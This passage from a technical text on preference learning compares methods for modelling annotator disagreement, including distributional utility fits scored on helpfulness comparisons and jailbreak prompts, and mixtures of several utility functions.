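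Saravanan and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 512 anonymous judgements per pair. They added between 2 and 64 repeated questions and the same number of questions that people could decline. A simple rule reliably chose the right response to disagreement only when it had both kinds of added question. The data came from the model that the method assumes, so the test confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how much human disagreement is stable.

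### Keeping the disagreement in the model

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect disagreement in ordinary comparisons by fitting a distribution of utilities to each response instead of one number. In one version, every response has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and

P(A ≻ B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that wins and loses unpredictably gets a large s. The researchers used Anthropic's public dialogue data, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and hid from the learner which was which. They then tested the fitted utilities on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer.

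**Table 19: utility functions trained on one or both criteria**

| | Harmful answer scores higher on jailbreaks | Correct on new helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| **Helpfulness data only** | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| **Harmlessness data only** | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| **Both, one number per response** | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| **Both, a distribution, judged by its average** | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| **Both, a distribution, judged by its low end** | 13.4% | 66.2% |

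The last two rows use a version that gives a probability to each of several utility levels. Judging responses by the low end of their distribution roughly halved the errors on jailbreaks compared with the ordinary fit, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. Judging them by the average made the jailbreak result worse than the ordinary fit's, so the distribution alone didn't help. The experiment tested scores for existing responses and didn't use those scores to train a policy. The disagreement was also between two sets of instructions, which is probably easier to detect than disagreement between people who follow the same instructions.

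A wide distribution shows that people disagree about a response, but not who disagrees. Halpern and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to fit a small set of utility functions whose combined votes match the pooled rates. For the three groups in Table 16, three equally weighted functions reproduce every 67% rate, which no single function can do. The developer can then draw one function at random for each answer, show several answers side by side, or let users choose the function closest to their own views. Functions that match the pooled rates may not correspond to real groups, as the two even splits showed. Halpern and colleagues also warn that always giving users answers fitted to their own preferences may narrow the information they see and reinforce what they already believe.
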